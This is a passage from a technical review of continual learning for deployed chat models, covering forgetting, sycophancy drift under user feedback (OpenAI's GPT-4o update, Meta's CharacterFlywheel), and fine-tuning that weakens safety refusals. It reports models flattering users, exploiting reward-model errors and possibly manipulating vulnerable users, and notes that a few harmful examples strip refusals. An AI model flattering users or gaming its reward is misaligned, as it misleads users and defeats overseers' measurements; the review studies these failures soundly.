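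The choice of prompts matters most. Learning without forgetting, the classic version of the method, uses the new task's inputs, and reached 46.9% in Red Hat's 15-task comparison. Many reinforcement learning systems likewise measure their KL penalty on the prompts they are currently training on. Luo, Wang and colleagues prove a bound that depends on old prompts instead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, answers have up to H tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on an old task, performance on that task can change by at most

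√( H · D / 2 ).

For answers of 100 tokens and D = 0.0002, the bound is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. For D = 0.02, it is 1, which rules out nothing. The bound is too loose to certify a real update, but it shows where to measure. In their experiments, a KL penalty on current prompts made models worse at learning new tasks and did not consistently improve final accuracy.

### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without added protection against it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions or software tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty). As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on six general benchmarks barely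 changed. The supervised models reached similar accuracy only by losing general ability, most sharply in maths. The same difference between methods appeared when a robot model was trained to pick up a can.

The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to where the model started. Suppose a model gives correct answer a with probability 0.4, correct answer b with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Rewarding correct answers and discarding wrong ones moves the model towards giving a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. The KL divergence of this result from the starting model is log 2, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If a supervised data set contains only answer b, training on it moves the model towards giving b every time, and the divergence of that result is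 log 10, or 2.30. The researchers prove that the policy gradient converges to the closest solution under idealised conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

To test the idea, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, which served as the old task. Across hundreds of runs, KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

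Supervised training on labels constructed to be correct and as close as possible to the original network's own answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers the model learns, and reinforcement learning is one way to find suitable ones. In a further test, two methods that trained on the model's own outputs caused less forgetting than two that used fixed data, whether or not the methods also learned from wrong answers.

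In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one task at a time and tested it on the others, and on competition maths and safety. For supervised training, they used answers from a larger Llama model.

| New task | Supervised: gain on it | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on it | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
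|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most cases, and the freshness of the data mattered more. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had generated before training still caused heavy forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. This is encouraging for companies that deploy every few hours, since each deployed version generates the training data for the next. Training on old logs, or on logs from another company's model, would not reduce forgetting as much.

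Other work also suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot models trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another forgot little, while supervised training in the same sequence caused heavy forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that supervised training can cause forgetting even if every example is correct, because the training also teaches the examples' style. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

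### Where the finding has limits

KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting less reliably than the first results suggested. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. When a small Llama model learned general knowledge, for example, the supervised run with the larger divergence forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one data set and often a negative one on another, with only six models in each comparison. However, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness fell as divergence grew. A company that has old prompts should measure divergence on them, because that is where forgetting would happen.

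Luo, Wang and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that reinforcement learning causes almost no forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used either tasks the models had probably seen before or only one narrow task. They instead used five recent tasks, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Their averages imply that the 4-billion-parameter model lost about 28 points per task to forgetting with supervised training, 14 with GRPO and 18 with GSPO, a GRPO variant that learned more. Scores on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 44.9% with supervised training and to 53.1% with GRPO.

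These results conflict less than the paper's title suggests. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised training, but training on five unfamiliar tasks in a row moved the model much further from its starting point than training on one familiar task would. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from what the model could already do. Small updates on ordinary requests are probably fairly safe, but teaching a deployed model something really new is riskier.

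### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a company sometimes has only examples of good answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) turns such examples into on-policy training. As in SDPO, the model answers a prompt on its own, then learns from how it would re-score each token of that answer given extra context. Here the context is a demonstration instead of feedback. This works only if a demonstration helps the model without making it copy. On a tool-use test, the base model solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% with a demonstration for each. Its outputs with the demonstration were also closer to its original behaviour (a distance of 0.68) than those of a model after supervised training (1.26).

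A model with 7 billion parameters learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with supervised training each skill declined as soon as the next task began. Distilling from the base model on general prompts restored only part of what the supervised models had lost. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and took four times as long. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than supervised training because the model couldn't make enough use of the demonstrations. Some models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text. The researchers leave learning from user conversations to future work.

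Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Denser ≠ Better* that training a model on its own outputs does not always prevent forgetting. They used SDPO to train a model on maths, science, tool use and programming, in that order. Its accuracy on a maths competition rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end, when its accuracy on tool use was 9.9%. A model trained with GRPO improved less at first but finished above the original model in every category. When the weights that produce SDPO's targets were updated quickly to match the latest model, performance fell to almost zero after the third stage.

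SDPO corrects every token, so each answer reinforces errors and formatting habits in its targets many times. In training on maths alone, refreshing the target only every ten steps repaired much of the damage. *iSDFT* (2026) proposes moving only part of the way towards the target. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves that self-distillation can preserve old solutions, but the collapse shows that real training may not satisfy such a theorem's assumptions. In CLaaS, SDPO caused less forgetting than the alternatives, but all the scenarios involved the same kind of task. Forgetting is a greater concern for a company whose traffic ranges from poetry to programming.

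### Choosing between adapters

A library of frozen adapters avoids overwriting but creates a routing problem, because users don't say which adapter their request needs. A layer with T adapters computes with

W + Σₜ gₜ(x) · BₜAₜ,

where gₜ(x) is the weight given to adapter t for request x. O-LoRA sets every weight to 1, so every adapter affects every request. GainLoRA trains a small network to choose the weights, but that network can itself forget.

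*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) combines adapters without training a router. The model's first layer, which never changes, turns each token into a vector. *Latent-LoRA* averages these vectors over each request and fits a few Gaussian clusters to the averages for each task. For a new request, it calculates each task's probability and blends the adapters in those proportions. At rank 16, each adapter has 256 trained parameters per matrix, compared with 131,072 for ordinary LoRA on a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The results below are for T5-Large, averaged over two task orders.

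| Method | Accuracy, 15 varied tasks | Forgetting | Accuracy, 15 classification tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 7.9% | 47.8 | 39.7% | 37.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 18.5% | 27.7 | 50.0% | 25.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 24.8% | 21.2 | 49.3% | 26.2 |
| O-LoRA | 30.6% | 14.2 | 71.5% | 3.8 |
| GainLoRA | 47.0% | 2.1 | 77.2% | 0.9 |
| Latent-LoRA | 49.2% | 0.01 | 79.9% | 0.7 |

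Routing clearly works when tasks look different. Requests from the same users look much alike from week to week, so the router would give each of 50 weekly adapters about 2% of the weight, which amounts to averaging them. The router also can't separate two requests that use similar words but need different treatment.

Memory-structured adapters aim to keep updates for different inputs separate within a single adapter. Le and Venkatesh divide an adapter into slots, and a small network, the router, decides from the input which slots to use and update. Similar inputs then change the same slots and leave the others mostly alone. Training gradually merges the results into one ordinary adapter, so the deployed model needs no router. Average final accuracy across their six models was 69.1%, about 8 points above plain LoRA, but the gain varied from one to two points for the two T5 models to 20 points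 for Qwen3-4B. The method averages its choice of slots over each batch, which assumes that most of a batch belongs to one task. Live traffic doesn't meet that assumption unless engineers first group similar requests.

Sparse memory layers separate tasks further by confining each update to the few table entries that its examples use, as the N-gram table in Wu's experiment does. Only tasks that share entries can then overwrite one another.

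### Rejecting or shrinking an update

Some forgetting will get past any of these methods, so a company can also check each update before merging it. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, measure how much an adapter disturbs earlier knowledge and accept it only if the result f stays within a budget ε. If it doesn't, the program searches for the largest factor α for which

f(α · BA) ≤ ε,

and merges the shrunken adapter. If even the smallest permitted α exceeds the budget, it rejects the update.

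The experiments compared three versions of f on Qwen2.5-7B. The first let accuracy on earlier questions fall by up to 7 points. The second let the model's uncertainty about its own answers rise by up to 0.08 bits per token, which would leave it about 95% as confident. The third allowed a KL divergence of up to 0.7 bits per token. Each version had 12 runs, and each run made eight factual edits in a row, with memory tested on the earlier edits. The accuracy limit gave the largest total improvement, although all three versions let the model drift by similar amounts.

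The main results compare the gates only with one another, so they don't show how much a gate helps compared with using none. They also report only the better of two evaluations for each gate. The method requires extra tests for every update, and more when it has to search for α. It protects only what the test questions cover. If a company compares each update with the version just before it, ten updates that each lose 5 points would all pass the accuracy gate, though together they could lose 50.

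### From labelled tasks to live traffic

Most of these experiments present 3 to 15 tasks one after another, each with a label and correct answers, and never return to a task once it ends. In live traffic, most kinds of request come back every day, which makes part of the problem easier because new data on common requests acts as replay. The risk of forgetting is greatest for rare requests. If one request in 10,000 concerns Fortran, a training batch of 14,000 conversations contains only one or two examples of it. A replay buffer should therefore oversample rare kinds of request rather than sample old traffic at random.

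Elastic weight consolidation, O-LoRA and Latent-LoRA all require known boundaries between tasks, which are harder to define in live traffic. The date of an update can serve as a boundary, but it does not separate one kind of request from another. Benchmark sequences are also short, since a company that updates every five hours would make 15 updates in about three days. Benchmarks with correct answers also don't test what happens when a method preserves something that users wrongly rewarded.

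Benchmark scores from different papers are hard to compare. On very similar sequences of 15 classification tasks with the same base model, plain LoRA's final score was 1.6% in Red Hat's comparison and 30% to 49%, depending on task order, in Rahimi Azghan and colleagues'. A large gain over plain LoRA may reflect a weak baseline more than a better method. The ranking of methods within one paper is more informative, but it is still likely to change on a company's own traffic.

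### With and without old data

If a company may keep old data, the evidence favours training on fresh outputs of the current model and adding replay for rare or important kinds of request. Several groups have found an advantage for such on-policy data in different models, and replay is easy to test by comparing runs with and without it. The company can have the deployed model answer the old prompts again, check the answers, and use the same prompts to measure how far the updated model has moved. The more complicated methods make sense if the company's score matrix still shows losses.

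Operators are often not allowed to keep past data, because licences, privacy laws and ownership rules can forbid it, as Red Hat's researchers point out. On-policy training remains possible because it needs only current traffic. The best addition is probably a penalty on changing the weights that earlier updates changed most. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this penalty, but it has been tried only on short sequences of labelled tasks. Separate adapters remain a good choice when each request comes with a reliable label. Engineers can also write a few hundred prompts for the abilities they most want the model to keep, then use them for distillation and for a gate like STABLE's without storing anyone's conversations.

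## Gradual changes in behaviour under user feedback

Methods that prevent forgetting do little to stop behavioural drift. If a model flatters its users more after each update while its test scores stay level, it may be learning accurately from a slightly flawed reward.

### How a small bias adds up

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how training on people's preferences can increase it. They analyse training that maximises a reward minus a KL penalty. The best solution gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

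π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)),

where π_base is the model before training, r is the reward, and β is larger when the KL penalty is weaker.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the model either agrees or corrects it. If agreeing always receives δ more reward than correcting, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βδ). If the bias is small and this factor is 1.1, a model that agreed 10% of the time agrees 10.9% of the time after one update, a change engineers could easily miss. If each update starts from the previous version and the bias stays the same, the model agrees 22% of the time after 10 updates, 55% after 25 and 94% after 52, although no single update adds more than 2.4 percentage points.

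When training is weak, one update changes p, the share of answers that agree with a falsehood, by roughly β · p(1 − p) · δ. Sycophancy therefore grows fastest on questions where the model already agrees about half the time, and very little where it almost never agrees.

Training on a reward that favours corrections on average can still make a model agree with users more often. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while an agreeing answer earns 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the tenth time. If β is the strength of training, agreement becomes rarer at β = 0.5. At β = 1 it becomes more common, because the average of e^(βr), where r is the reward, is 2.91 for agreeing answers and 2.72 for corrections. Increasing β gives more weight to the rare agreeing answers with very high rewards.

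Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. The company can only penalise behaviour it can detect, so the method can't help with a bias that nobody has noticed.

Asking several people to judge the same answer doesn't reliably expose the bias either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters working under the same conditions can share a bias, and a quality check based on their agreement will leave it in the data.

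### How users and models change each other

Users adapt to a new version, and their reactions become training data for the next one. Someone who receives praise for a rough idea may bring more rough ideas, while someone who dislikes the praise may leave and stop giving feedback. In both cases, the next batch of data would overstate how popular flattery was.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses a simple version of this loop, in which each training set mixes outputs from earlier models with data from a stable, high-quality source. In the idealised case, the new model's distribution P_{t+1} exactly equals Q_t, the distribution of the training mixture used after round t. A fairly small share of real data is enough to stabilise the process.

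Suppose 2% of human-written answers contain a certain phrase, and selecting the model's best outputs for training raises the phrase's share among those outputs by one percentage point each round. If a tenth of the training data is human-written, the model's use of the phrase levels off at 11%. Without human-written data, it rises by a point every round. Human-written data therefore limits the drift but doesn't remove the bias, and the limit rises if people start copying the phrase from the model.

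Some evidence suggests that people adapt in this way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that models learn users' beliefs and entrench them by repeating them back. It reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. The timing fits the hypothesis, although a release can also change who uses a product and what they use it for.

Giving each user a separate model may preserve more variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated writers and models adapting to each other, and found that the writers' diversity was higher in the long run when each model learned more from its own writer's feedback. With fully personal feedback, diversity ended at 0.171, close to its starting value of about 0.175. The personalised models all started from the same base, so they pulled the writers towards one style before the writers later moved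 back.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

Over-optimization usually follows a period of real improvement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how a chat model's answers get better at first and then often get worse, although the reward model's score keeps rising. This happens because the chat model starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model mistakenly gives some of them high scores.

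Collecting new preferences on the model's latest answers reduces over-optimization. Wolf and colleagues used a larger model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true ones. In the first round, a chat model's true scores fell below zero once it reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. After four rounds of new preferences, the scores stayed positive at that distance. However, every design they tested still showed some over-optimization after four rounds, and most improved little after the third.

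A reward model also goes out of date as the chat model and its users change. At Meta, a reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch of stored conversations, but only 57.2% in a batch from 18 October. On live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Retraining on the newer data restored its accuracy, but new data can bring in new biases.

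### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how this happened.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, engineers started from a pre-trained base model, fine-tuned it on examples of ideal answers and then used reinforcement learning with several rewards. They tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one candidate. The April candidate included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

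Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward favours correcting a user's mistake by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards agreement by 0.4. After any one change, the reward would still favour correcting the user by 0.6, but after all three it would favour agreeing by 0.2. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this reversal.

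Offline tests of the combined candidate's abilities and behaviour also generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, and the new reward came from the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well on both.

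Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the test results, and launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, considers it the company's biggest mistake.

The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday a problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

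OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible but hard to combine with frequent updates, because the company may have replaced a version several times by the time a user gives an opinion on it three months later.

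### What later accounts add

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Engineers had made many candidates for the April update to ChatGPT. One, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

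Their report also suggests that the warning was more specific than OpenAI implied. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees said that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, and remarks by chief executive Sam Altman suggest that GG was also too sycophantic. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima likewise says that the restored model remained sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. The drift had evidently begun before April, so the rollback undid only the latest part of it.

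The same report says that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between slightly different answers, so thumbs-up ratings were only one way users' preferences shaped the model. Another Wall Street Journal passage, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, says that early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, so a model can apparently become much better liked without becoming noticeably more capable.

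When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had asked for more time to move their creative work and other uses to a new model. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Feedback from users attached to GPT-4o would presumably have rewarded some of the behaviour that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

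### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for updating the chat models that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions, seven from before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight from after. Meta built each version from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released model, using supervised fine-tuning, then a short stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

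The main reward came from a model that learned to predict trained annotators' rankings. The annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then ranked alternative responses by how engaging they were.

Meta also tested five signals from ordinary users: replying within ten minutes, reacting with a "love" emoji, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. For each signal, Meta trained a separate model to predict whether a response would trigger it. Only the predictors for replies and thumbs-up were reliable enough to use. Meta used them only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, by ranking several responses to the same prompt.

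Nie and colleagues explain why they kept these signals out of reinforcement learning. Users often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the answer that follows, so rewarding thumbs-ups favours wordy answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so training on these ratings can reproduce ChatGPT's problem. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract more positive ratings than others, so a predictor can score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the response. The predictors also relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

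The choice of prompts can also cause drift. The team tried to select difficult prompts by looking for low average reward scores, but long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty. As a result, role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times too often. The team then switched to prompts where the scores of the model's responses varied widely.

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each public version against the version it was then serving. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. The reward model's win rate is the share of prompts on which it ranked the new version's response above the old one's.

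| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | **70.7%** | **43.7%** | +0.1% | **−2.9%** |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
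| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements. Version 8 is doubtful because its breadth fell slightly and both of its changes were within the margin of error. Some later gains also came from new features. Adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, which was that version's entire gain on the measure.

### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

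Version 12 was clearly over-optimized. Its win rate under the reward model was 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Active users also engaged with it less than with version 11. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model could not score accurately.

Meta responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65% and ideally be around 60%. It may seem odd to reject a model for scoring too well, but the reward model's accuracy shows why a very high score is suspicious. Suppose the reward model matches annotators' choices 72.5% of the time and is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. If annotators would prefer the new version on a share t of prompts, the expected win rate is

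0.725t + 0.275(1 − t).

Version 12's win rate of 70.7% would then require annotators to prefer the new version 96% of the time. Before the launch, Meta had annotators compare each version with its predecessor, and they never preferred the new one more than 52.5% of the time. The reward model's win rates for those versions ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. The simplest explanation for version 12's score is that the chat model had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

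The exact limit of 65% has much weaker support. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the new limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% in their own results and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 was also above 65% and did well. Version 12, the one that failed, had a 27-point gap between its two win rates, compared with 11 points for version 14 and 3 for version 11. A large gap may therefore be a better warning than a high win rate alone, although one failure isn't enough to set a reliable limit for either.

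### Tracking length, emojis and stock phrases

A reward model can learn to favour a style that happens to go with good answers. Meta therefore tracks features such as response length, formatting, emoji count and phrases like "I feel like". Engineers compare how often each feature appears in preferred and rejected responses, and in the examples that the selection process accepts and discards. They also measure the model's outputs after each stage of training, which can show the stage at which a pattern began.

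At one point, 4.1% of the model's responses contained "OMG" and 3.2% contained "mind blown". The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning prompts, which cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

Correcting the reward alone may not be enough to prevent a gradual change in behaviour. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward their use. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to emojis in the training prompts, because the model imitates the style of earlier messages in a conversation. They now clean the prompts as well.

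Nie and colleagues describe a sharp increase in emojis in deployed versions 11 and 12, but their published figures show emojis in 15.9% and 16.7% of responses, down from 20.2% in version 10. Their list of tracked features also omits flattery and agreement with false claims, which were central to OpenAI's failure. The share of responses with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. They regard this as an improvement, but growing sycophancy would produce the same trend.

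### Is engagement the right target?

In making Meta's case for engagement, Nie and colleagues argue that people use social chat for entertainment and connection, so being good company matters more than knowing the most facts. No program can check whether a conversation was enjoyable, and there are few standard tests of it, but a company can run a controlled experiment with real users to measure whether they return and keep talking. Meta handles safety separately, with filters and reviews, and also tests how well the model follows a character's instructions. Violations of those instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, while engagement also improved.

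This is a reasonable argument for measuring engagement but a weaker one for maximising it, because people may return to a chatbot that is bad for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who are already struggling may use it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, but a company can't assume that more use is better for the user. A model trained to hold attention may also learn to manipulate vulnerable users.

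The engagement figures also have technical limits. A seven-day test can't measure whether people will be glad of their conversations a year later. Depth counts only active users, so it can rise because casual users have left. The HH version of GPT-4o passed a test of this kind because more users came back to it each day. Engagement helped detect that people disliked version 12, and this is probably its best use, alongside separate tests of honesty and well-being that can stop a release.

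OpenAI also kept trying to increase use of ChatGPT after the rollback. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because their return shows that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

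### Why restarting does not remove drift

OpenAI and Meta both built their updates from a base model instead of continuing from the previous version's weights. This prevents one kind of drift, in which a bias in the reward compounds with each update. In the earlier example, where a biased reward multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.1, a model that restarts from the same base agrees 10.9% of the time after every update instead of rising to 94%.

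The calculation assumes that the reward and the training data stay the same, but they changed at both companies. OpenAI added a reward for thumbs-up ratings and weakened the one that had restrained flattery. Meta retrained its reward models on new conversations and selected new fine-tuning examples from recent traffic. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations increased engagement depth by 10.6% compared with training on older prompts, but it can also pass that version's habits on to the next one.

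OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later case in which a habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins, passed from one model to another through data. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language, and in 76.2% of the data sets it checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures.

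The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made creature words more common, outputs containing those words became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on the examples made the words still more common. Engineers found many of these outputs in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

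OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before engineers found the cause, so they added an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid talking about creatures. The model's overuse of "goblin" was fairly easy to trace because a program can count the word. Excessive agreement is harder to trace because there is no single word to search for. Many users also like it, so a company could carry it through several generations of models before anyone looks for the cause.

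## Safety risks of learning from users

Companies train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest with users. Later training on users' conversations can weaken these refusals, cause a narrow fault to spread to the model's behavior in general, or teach the model to manipulate some users. It can also store private details in the model's weights and lead the model to repeat a hostile user's false claims to everyone else.

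### Harmless data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data weakened refusals, though less.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why fine-tuning weakens refusals. One is that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, so later training easily overrides it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the internal routing that leads from a harmful request to a refusal. This would also explain why Zheng and colleagues could restore refusals with only ten examples.

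Users often complain when a model refuses a harmless request, and a company will want to train on those complaints. Such training may also make the model answer harmful requests. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmless requests that it had at first refused. When the model could identify which requests to answer from a superficial feature of the prompts, it afterwards answered only 5% of harmful requests. Without such a feature, it answered 69%, apparently because it had learned to refuse less in general. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers had built the data to provoke refusals. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in their tests.

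Other experiments found more damage from ordinary data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on 5,000 school maths problems, and it then complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. The rate was 46.4% after training on code and 6.2% after training on film reviews. The researchers had themselves trained this model to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples, so a commercial model with more safety training may be less affected. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on maths in two models that already had safety training.

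### Repeated updates

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. It merged a rank-16 adapter into the weights after each task and tested all six task orders. Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of harmful requests before this training and 33.5% on average afterwards. Mistral-7B's compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7%.

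Both models became less safe under every task order, but Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on science questions raised the rate to only 10.4% when that task came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when it came last. So passing a safety test after one update is weak evidence that the model will still be safe after the next.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tracked Llama-2-7B-Chat through five updates. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9. The score is the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for freedom from bias. Even if the refusal rate had dropped to zero, the average of the other two scores would have had to fall from at least 87 to at most 37. Such a broad decline is surprising because the model's general knowledge score had barely changed after three updates, so the exact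 figures deserve some caution.

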